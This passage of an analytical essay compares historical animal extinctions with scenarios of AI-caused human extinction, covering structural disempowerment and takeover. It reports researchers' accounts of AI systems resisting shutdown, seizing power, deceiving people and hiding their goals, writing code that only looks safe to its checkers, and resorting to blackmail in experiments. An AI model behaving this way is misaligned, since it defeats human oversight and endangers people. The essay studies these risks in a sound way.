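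These figures support Lee's view for the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because Cotra's forecast depends on future AI systems speeding up robotics, and current robot sales cannot show whether that will happen. AI will probably need people for at least several more years, and possibly for decades.

Until then, AI's dependence on human labour protects people against extinction but not against losing control. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that still needed human labour could influence political leaders, pay people to do its work or hack into essential infrastructure. It might also need only the people who keep its supplies running, far fewer than eight billion. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have a reason to end its dependence on people as soon as it could.

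A further warning comes from the Ice Age, when the first Americans may have helped wipe out the giant animals they depended on for food, since no single band could protect the herds. A superintelligent AI would understand its dependence on humans better than those hunters understood theirs on the herds, but whether it could act on that understanding might depend on what other AI systems were doing.

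### How much energy would AI have to use?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That was a little under 2 per cent of the roughly 28,000 TWh the world uses each year, and AI accounted for only part of it.

Human bodies use far more energy than data centres do. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a person runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity runs on about 800 gigawatts. That is about 7,000 TWh of food energy a year, more than 14 times as much as data centres used in 2025.

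AI could threaten human survival by taking the land that grows food. Merely using as much electricity as everyone uses now would not do so, because people can build more power stations. If data centres had run entirely on solar farms in 2025, and each square metre of solar farm had supplied an average of 10 watts, day and night, the farms would have covered about 5,500 square kilometres. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so data centres' electricity use would have to grow about 2,900 times before the solar farms covered an equal area.

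| Yearly growth in data-centre electricity use | Years to match the world's present electricity use | Years to need an area equal to all cropland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 29 | 57 |
| 30% | 15 | 30 |
| 100% | 6 | 11 |

Few things that large grow by 15 per cent a year for 57 years, and developers could put many of the solar farms in deserts. Long before cropland ran short, high electricity prices could seriously harm people who could not afford them. But people live almost everywhere and eat many different foods, so they are much less vulnerable to extinction than a fish that lives in one lake.

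The forecasts of extinction instead assume that AI systems would run the expansion themselves and not stop when people objected. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if AI systems seized almost all power, their industry would keep growing until it killed everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the systems had some reason to prevent this.

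*John Clark Levin's Shortform* replies that people would fight back. Levin thinks AI industry is unlikely to kill people passively and incidentally, because this would require humans to lose all their power almost at once. The long-spine bream could do nothing about the people who drained its lake, whereas humans would notice what was happening and try to stop it. They might fail, but they could die as a side effect only if they had already lost the power to resist.

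### Would AI trade with people?

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this objection is based on a misunderstanding of why humans don't.

Ants could do useful work for people, though the ant analogy suggests they have nothing to offer. They could clean the inside of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into tiny cracks, and nobody can force them to. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. At $5 a day, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner would charge.

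Humans can't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Even a simple deal, in which the ants left a kitchen in return for a plate of honey outside, would benefit both sides. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. But Grace acknowledges that AI may have less reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants, because ants can do many things that humans cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can.

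Nate Soares builds on that difference in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn the atoms in their bodies into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell steeply after people invented the car, and the remaining horses survive mostly because people like them. He thinks cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful.

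Economists have a reason to expect trade even when one side is better at everything. This is the law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky explains with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

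Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But if it trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries save time. In the same way, people might have something to sell to an AI that could do every job better than they could.

However, the example assumes that Sylvania will still exist if it doesn't trade. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $20 a day if the AI used them for something else. An AI that cared only about its own gain would do better by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Horses were in this position when their work became worth less than the cost of feeding them.

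Unlike horses, humans own their land and labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes trading partners own themselves. If a dictator had conquered Portugal and forced its people to make wine, the theory would show how to divide the work efficiently, but not whether the Portuguese would be better off. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that even when both parties trade freely, the theory doesn't predict how they will share the gains.

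Grace is right that ants are a poor comparison, because people can make deals with AI. Those deals will protect people only while their work is worth more than the resources they live on, or while they are strong enough to defend what they own. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about peace between countries with nuclear weapons, which is stable as long as each can destroy the other, but not if one finds a way to win with near certainty.

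### Would an AI spare people because it was cheap?

Another hope is that a superintelligence would have so many resources that it would leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives less than one-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky replies that an indifferent AI has no reason to give up sunlight for humans just because the amount is small. He compares that sunlight to $77 from the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who then had $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Soares adds that an AI might have a reason to kill people, since humans who had built one superintelligence could build another that would compete with it.

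One critic, commenting on Soares's post, accepts that a completely indifferent AI might kill everyone but doubts that an AI would be completely indifferent. The critic guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals that matter little to them. If an AI would give up so little by sparing humans, even a tiny preference for keeping them alive could be enough for it to do so. The critic also thinks a superintelligence could use less than a trillionth of its resources to prevent humans from building a rival.

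In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AI systems were impatient, failed to act on such a minor goal or were racing one another. After including the risk of deaths during the takeover itself, he estimates that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25 per cent of the time and kill about half of all people on average. He calls these notes low-effort and very speculative.

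Yudkowsky agrees in a podcast interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. But he thinks making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time but still needs all of the software.

He and Soares develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI's slight preference for preserving humanity would interact with its other preferences, so it might keep people only after altering them. Similarly, even humans who want to protect nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children or parasites that cause terrible pain. An AI might also interpret "people getting what they want" in a way that ruined their lives. In another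 supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say they still expect an AI to use up the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity.

These are good reasons to doubt that slight care would give people a good future. They are weaker reasons to expect extinction, because some of the strange outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would leave people alive.

The animal record offers a little evidence on each side. Protecting the last thylacines would have cost Tasmania very little, but few officials cared about them, and the species died out. People have spared many other species that they care about only slightly, usually by giving up far more than a billionth of their resources. The most important question is therefore whether an AI would care about people at all, which depends largely on how people make it.

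### Does it matter that people build the AI?

People choose how to train AI systems and can test them before giving them any power, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that this could be enough to keep AI safe. While an AI is only slightly more intelligent than humans, people can shape its behaviour through the rewards it receives in training. Once they have made it safe, it can help them train a slightly more intelligent one, and so on.

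This plan is promising because people never have to control a system far beyond their understanding without help. But mistakes can build up. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of success and the steps were independent, ten steps would all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. The odds might be better if people could detect and repeat a failed step, or worse if an unsafe system concealed its own faults and those of the next system.

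Bengio and colleagues explain why a step might fail. One problem is goal misspecification, in which developers give an AI a goal that does not exactly match what they want. They compare specifying a goal exactly to writing a law with no loopholes, which is difficult when people are looking for ways around it. Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training but different behaviour later. For example, an AI rewarded for writing safe code might learn to write code that looks safe to whoever checks it. The two goals would lead to the same behaviour until the AI found a flaw that the checker could not see.

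People have had similar trouble when they released animals to control pests. The rosy wolfsnails that officials released on Tahiti and Moorea ate native snails instead of the pest snails they were meant to control, and nobody could remove them. Developers have far more influence over an AI than those officials had over the wolfsnails, because they can change its training and, for now, switch it off.

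AI agents harmed outside parties in 2026 while pursuing tasks that people had given them. These incidents show that an AI can cause harm without hostility, but they are weak evidence about extinction because the agents still depended on computers that people controlled, and the harm was far too small to threaten human survival. Such incidents also give developers a chance to correct their mistakes, whereas animals had no similar chance when they first met human hunters.

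Humans can also see the danger coming, study it, argue about it and agree to limit it, as whaling nations agreed to limit whaling once most of the whales were dead. Barnett expects society to respond strongly as AI improves. Bengio and colleagues think that countries and companies will have to coordinate worldwide, and that this will be easier if safer kinds of AI can provide many of the same benefits. But they warn that researchers have already observed AI systems deceiving people in several settings. If an AI successfully hid its goals, people might not recognise the danger until it was too late.

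Whether these advantages will be enough depends on facts about AI that we can't learn from animal extinctions. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. No extinct species could shape the species that destroyed it, so we can't estimate from past extinctions how much that ability helps.

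The table compares the position of humans today with that of the animals that died out:

| Condition | Present for the animals? | Present for humans now? | Could it change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other side is far more powerful | Yes, in most cases | No | Yes, if AI becomes far more capable and people give it control or it seizes control |
| The other side can live without them | Usually, because people had other food or other land | No, AI needs human labour | Yes, if robots can run mines, power stations and chip factories |
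| The two sides compete for the same resources | Often, especially for land and water | Very little | Yes, if AI industry grows enormously and people cannot stop it |
| The other side kills them directly | Often, by hunting | No, except where people use AI in weapons | Yes, if AI controls weapons or creates diseases |
| They cannot make deals with the other side | Yes | No | Yes, if human work loses its value and people cannot defend what they own |
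| The other side gives their survival little or no weight | Often, though some hunters did not know of the danger | Uncertain | Yes, for better or worse, depending on training |
| They cannot shape what the other side wants | Yes, almost entirely | No, but present methods are unreliable | Yes, if training fails or AI systems design their successors without people |
| They cannot foresee the danger and organise against it | Yes | No | Yes, if AI systems hide their goals |

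## Does the record fit structural risk or AI takeover?

People still control the mines, power stations and weapons that an AI would need to operate without people. Companies and governments might give up that control piece by piece because their rivals were doing the same (structural risk), or AI systems might take it in pursuit of their own goals (takeover). Supporters of either view can find evidence in the animal extinctions.

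### Extinction with nobody in charge

Nobody planned the extinction of the moa or the passenger pigeon, and the people who killed the birds were leaderless and replaceable. In the earlier example of 20 bands hunting a slow-breeding herd, the herd dies out after about 680 years. If one band leaves, the other 19 still kill 76 animals a year, one more than the herd can sustain, and it dies out after about 1,700 years. If the remaining bands also kill the missing band's share, its departure changes nothing. The herd survives only if at least two bands leave and the others don't kill more to make up the difference.

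The harm builds up over 680 years, or about 27 generations of 25 years each. Someone trying to assign blame would find thousands of people who had each killed a few animals for food.

An extinction can follow this pattern even if nobody hunts the species. The miners, sailors and settlers who brought foreign animals to Christmas Island over about 90 years could contribute to an extinction without knowing what the others had brought. If the ship that carried the first black rats had sunk on the way, a later ship would probably have brought some.

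### AI disasters with no single cause

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. In one, the "Production Web", companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade with one another, until together they can run without anyone else. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they are too dependent on them to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

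Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand regular reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the stricter countries give way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going. The bands of hunters fit this description well.

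*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such an economy might stop serving people. Krueger, who had earlier compared AI with humans outcompeting other species, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies and governments look after people partly because they need them. In the United States, for example, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and spend it on things people want. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that rely on oil revenue.

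At first people might grow richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might later outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities in an economy that looked prosperous. They compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

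This process could be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, not the output of a model.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds a reason to expect the AI systems themselves to behave worse over time. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three, because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Hendrycks calls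 such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

Selection does not always favour traits that harm people, however. Farmers have bred cattle to be easier to handle than aurochs, and AI companies also have customers who want obedient systems. Hendrycks replies that customers may choose systems that only appear useful. This problem is serious if AI systems know more than the people who judge them, but much less so where mistakes are easy to see.

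Another version of the structural view does not require AI to outcompete anyone. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one sudden event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This resembles the mixed explanation of the Ice Age extinctions, in which a changing climate weakened animal populations and hunters then drove them extinct. But society could collapse in this way even if every AI system remained less capable than people. The extinction precedent therefore gives the accumulative view little support, because it is about a weaker party meeting a stronger one.

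### Moravec's marsupials

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a purely economic route to human extinction in his 1998 book *Robot*. He expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space, raising their prices until humans could no longer afford to live and died out. He compared this to what happened in South America, an island continent for tens of millions of years. When a land bridge joined it to North America, he wrote, slightly more efficient placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

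The fossils do not support this account. Many of South America's large plant-eaters, including its native hoofed mammals and ground sloths, were not marsupials. The main mammal predators were sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials. Francisco Prevosti, Analía Forasiepi and Natalia Zimicz found in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America* (2013) that sparassodonts had been declining long before large cats and dogs arrived from the north. The northern carnivores that overlapped with them were mostly omnivorous relatives of raccoons, so direct competition is an unlikely cause of their decline. More than 100 species of marsupial still live in the Americas, and one of them, the Virginia opossum, has spread as far north as Canada.

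*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo et al., 2020) used about 20,000 fossil records and found that, overall, native South American mammals died out at a higher rate than the newcomers. This does not show that the newcomers were responsible, since the climate and vegetation were also changing.

The idea behind Moravec's forecast, that rising prices can exclude people, makes sense without the marsupials. Suppose someone with a fixed income spends a tenth of it on food, and food prices rise by 10 per cent a year. After about 24 years, food would take their whole income. Someone who owned farmland would get richer as its price rose. Moravec limited his forecast to a completely free market, and thought that governments could support people for a long time by taxing the robot industries. Kulveit and colleagues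 doubt that ownership would protect people for ever. They cite a comparison with England's landowning aristocrats, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Would people let it happen?

Unlike the mammoths that humans hunted, people can object to what companies and governments do with AI, including by passing laws. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says their scenarios include feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. In his view, people respond to their beliefs about a technology as well as to its actual effects, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause political movements or serious conflict before the AI exists.

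This is a good reason to doubt any scenario that runs smoothly from today's trends to extinction. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians, and that governments with AI police and surveillance would have less to fear from protests. Opposition might also fail for ordinary reasons. Some people tried to enforce game laws at the passenger pigeons' nesting sites, and the birds still died out.

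Competition may be weaker than these scenarios assume. A commenter on Critch's post points out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, legal liability and market forces have prevented a race to the bottom on safety. But an AI that had spread to many computers would be much harder for regulators to recall than a dangerous drug.

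### The takeover reading

Counting the hunters can distract from what happened to the animals. It made no difference to New Zealand's moa, for example, whether the hunters had a leader. People were the first species whose actions could determine whether the moa survived, and they gave its survival too little weight, if they thought about it at all.

Bostrom gave an early version of this reading for AI in 2002, in which a single system causes the disaster. As Kasirzadeh quotes him, he feared that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that led it to destroy humanity, and that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so.

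Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, put the argument in a more general form in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. It has four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These systems will be agents that pursue large-scale goals.
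3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

None of these steps requires a single AI. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems could similarly compete, bargain and fight with one another while leaving humans out. He is concerned with whether nearly all people permanently lose power, to one system or to many. He adds that harmful behaviour by many uncoordinated systems could amount to a catastrophe that no one of them caused.

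Carlsmith also explains why people might release dangerous systems, using an imaginary breed of chimpanzee. Scientists engineer chimps that are cleverer than humans and give them food and entertainment in exchange for designing vaccines, weapons and election campaigns. The chimps don't care about people, but they cooperate as long as it benefits them. Politicians who refuse to use them lose elections, and companies that refuse fall behind. As people rely on the chimps for more, the chimps get chances to seize power, and some take them. In this story, people give the chimps influence because of competition, but some chimps use it to seize power because of their own goals.

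The animal record shows that a more powerful species can destroy others because its goals leave them out, but it doesn't show how AI systems would gain power over people who were trying to stop them. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with the AI systems he worries about, which would work to defeat human efforts to contain them. Ice Age hunters had to outwit individual mammoths, but they never faced an organized effort by mammoths to keep them out of America.

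### Four tests

The extinctions can help show how much of the harm was due to competition and how much to what people wanted. The answers are judgements, because nobody can rerun an extinction.

| Case | Would removing one participant have saved it? | Would one decision-maker with the same values have spared it? | Would the same people with different values have spared it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
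| Moa | No | Only if patient and aware of the danger | Probably, if most hunters had held back |
| Christmas Island's native rats | Probably not | No | Probably not, because nobody foresaw the disease |
| Christmas Island pipistrelle | Unlikely | No | Possibly, with an earlier rescue |
| *Partula* snails on Moorea | Possibly | No | Possibly, if officials had been more cautious |
| Thylacine | Unlikely | No | Probably, with earlier protection |

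Removing one participant usually would not have changed the outcome, which favours the structural reading. The exceptions are cases where a few people made one important decision. If officials had refused to release the rosy wolfsnail, Moorea's native snails might still live in the wild. The thylacine is a harder case. Tasmania's parliament approved the bounty by a single vote, so one politician might have prevented the bounty, but farmers would still have killed thylacines to protect their sheep.

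If competition was the main cause of these extinctions, a single decision-maker with the same values should have spared the species. For several species, that probably would not have happened. One government had authority over Tasmania and another over Christmas Island, and neither acted in time. Even for hunted animals, a sole owner who cared only about profit might have sold every member of a slow-breeding species. The moa case is less clear, because a chief who controlled all the hunting would still have needed patience and an awareness of the danger.

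**Would the same competitors with different values have spared the species?** They often would have, if they knew about the danger and enough of them cared. In southern Madagascar, the Tandroy people have a taboo against eating the radiated tortoise, and those who share it leave the animals alone without a ruler enforcing a quota. But outsiders who don't share the taboo collect the tortoises for food and to sell as pets, and the species is now critically endangered. Good values protected the tortoise only where nearly everybody held them. This suggests that a few companies with careful AI systems could not protect people from the careless systems of others.

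The animals that humans endangered or drove extinct did not lose control in the way that people fear losing it to AI. People fear losing the control they have through laws, property, armies and the ability to switch a machine off. The animals never had control of this kind. Moas never governed New Zealand, and gorillas never decided what would happen to their species. Humans gained a power over these animals that nobody had held before.

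The near-extinction of the bison comes closer, if we count the Native Americans of the Plains as victims along with the animals. The Plains peoples had controlled their own food supply and much of their own land. The killing was structural in that no single hide hunter was essential to it, but it also helped the federal government confine the Plains peoples to reservations. They understood what was happening and fought back, so people who foresee and resist a loss of control may still fail to prevent it.

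### How the two readings fit together

The structural and takeover framings answer different questions. One is about how the parties causing the harm are organised, and the other is about who ends up with power over whom. A disaster can therefore fit both, as the moa's extinction does, or only one of them:

| | AI systems gain power over people | No AI system gains power over people |
| --- | --- | --- |
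| One main actor | A single superintelligence follows the wrong goals (Bostrom) | One group uses AI to create a lethal disease |
| Many actors | Automated companies outgrow human control (Critch), or many AI systems seek power separately (Carlsmith) | Harms accumulate until society collapses (Kasirzadeh) |

Critch also describes a "flash war" that belongs in the bottom right of the table. Two countries each set up an AI system to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Neither AI wants power or gains any. The causes are the malfunction and the countries' policy of answering threats with greater threats.

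The animal record is least informative about disasters in which nobody gains power over anybody else. It is more informative about disasters with many actors in which one side does gain power, because humans were many and animals lost out to them. It is an awkward precedent for a single superintelligence with one plan, because the mammoths died out without humans ever having such a plan.

Critch likewise treats the two kinds of explanation as compatible, like chemical and biological accounts of the human body. One explanation could be that the combined behaviour of many AI systems destroyed humanity, and another that competition to increase production gradually excluded humans. Both could be true of the same event, but they suggest different ways to prevent it.

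### Should people work first on AI's goals or on competition?

If the danger comes mainly from AI systems' goals, the first task is to make sure those goals are the ones people intend, or at least that the systems do not seek power when they should not. Developers could study how training shapes an AI's goals, look for signs of deception, and limit what a system can do until they understand it better. Carlsmith worries more about systems that pass every test than about clearly useless or disobedient ones, because nobody would choose to release those.

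Kulveit and colleagues argue that success at this would not be enough, because each AI could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole became less and less important to the economy and the state. They want researchers to measure how much of the economy AI controls, and governments to consider requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing the income that AI generates. They admit that such measures would cost money, so companies would look for ways around them and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

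Another reader of Critch's post objected to this emphasis, replying that the biggest problems do come from agents and their goals and that the post distracts from them. The Production Web gives this objection some support. In every version, the automated companies' real objectives come from training, are opaque, and turn out to conflict with human survival. If the companies had reliably pursued what people wanted, they would have had a reason to protect the farmland and water. Competition might have made that costly, but it would not have been the only thing guiding them.

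The earlier model of a herd's owner, with its discount rate (d), growth rate (r) and yearly value of a living animal (v), can show how goals and competition interact. When few animals are left, sparing one pays if v + r is greater than d. Now suppose that there are rivals, who each year have a chance p of killing any animal that the first hunter spares. Sparing it then pays only if:

v > d − r + p

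| Yearly chance that a rival kills the animal (p) | How much a hunter must value it alive (v), with d = 0.05 and r = 0.03 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | More than 2% of its price a year |
| 10% | More than 12% |
| 50% | More than 52% |

Less competition would therefore let the animals survive among people who care about them only a little. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI, and people are not prey, but the model gives a reason to put AI's goals ahead of reducing competition. Strong enough concern for people could protect them even under competition, but ending competition could not protect them if AI were completely indifferent.

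Hendrycks's argument weakens this conclusion, because v is constant in the model. If AI systems that care about people earn less than those that do not, companies may stop using them, and v will fall over time. Competition also affects how carefully developers work. Carlsmith points out that time spent on safety leaves less time for making a system more capable, so the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

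Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, go further and doubt that better training can solve the problem. They argue that language models that resort to blackmail in experiments are reproducing patterns from human negotiations in which one side has far more power than the other. They want governance to address how AI amplifies such behaviour, as well as the intentions of each model. But a model can know how blackmail works without using it, as most people do. Sornette and colleagues also accept that constraints on models reduce the risk in many situations.

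Some measures that reduce one danger could make the other worse. Merging all advanced AI projects into one would end the race between them, but everything would then depend on the goals of one project and its systems. Making AI more reliable would reduce the danger of takeover but also give companies and governments another reason to replace people with it. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would help people who lost their jobs but would do nothing to stop a system that was seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues add that people living on these payments would depend heavily on a government that no longer needed their work.

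Rules that limit every competitor avoid the first of these problems. The whaling moratorium restrained rival fleets without giving any one of them control of all the whales. A similar agreement on AI could slow the race and give researchers more time to work on AI systems' goals, so it would be useful on either reading. But it would be harder to enforce than the whaling rules if a small group could develop dangerous AI in secret.

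The choice also depends on who is making it. A developer can study the goals of its own systems on its own, but it can't end a race by itself, just as one band of hunters couldn't save a herd that others were also hunting. Governments can set rules for many developers at once, although they compete with one another too. Critch thinks that both kinds of work are valuable and arguably necessary. Which is more urgent depends on whether AI systems become able to seize power before or after people have handed most of it over. The animals had no power to hand over, so their history doesn't help answer that question.
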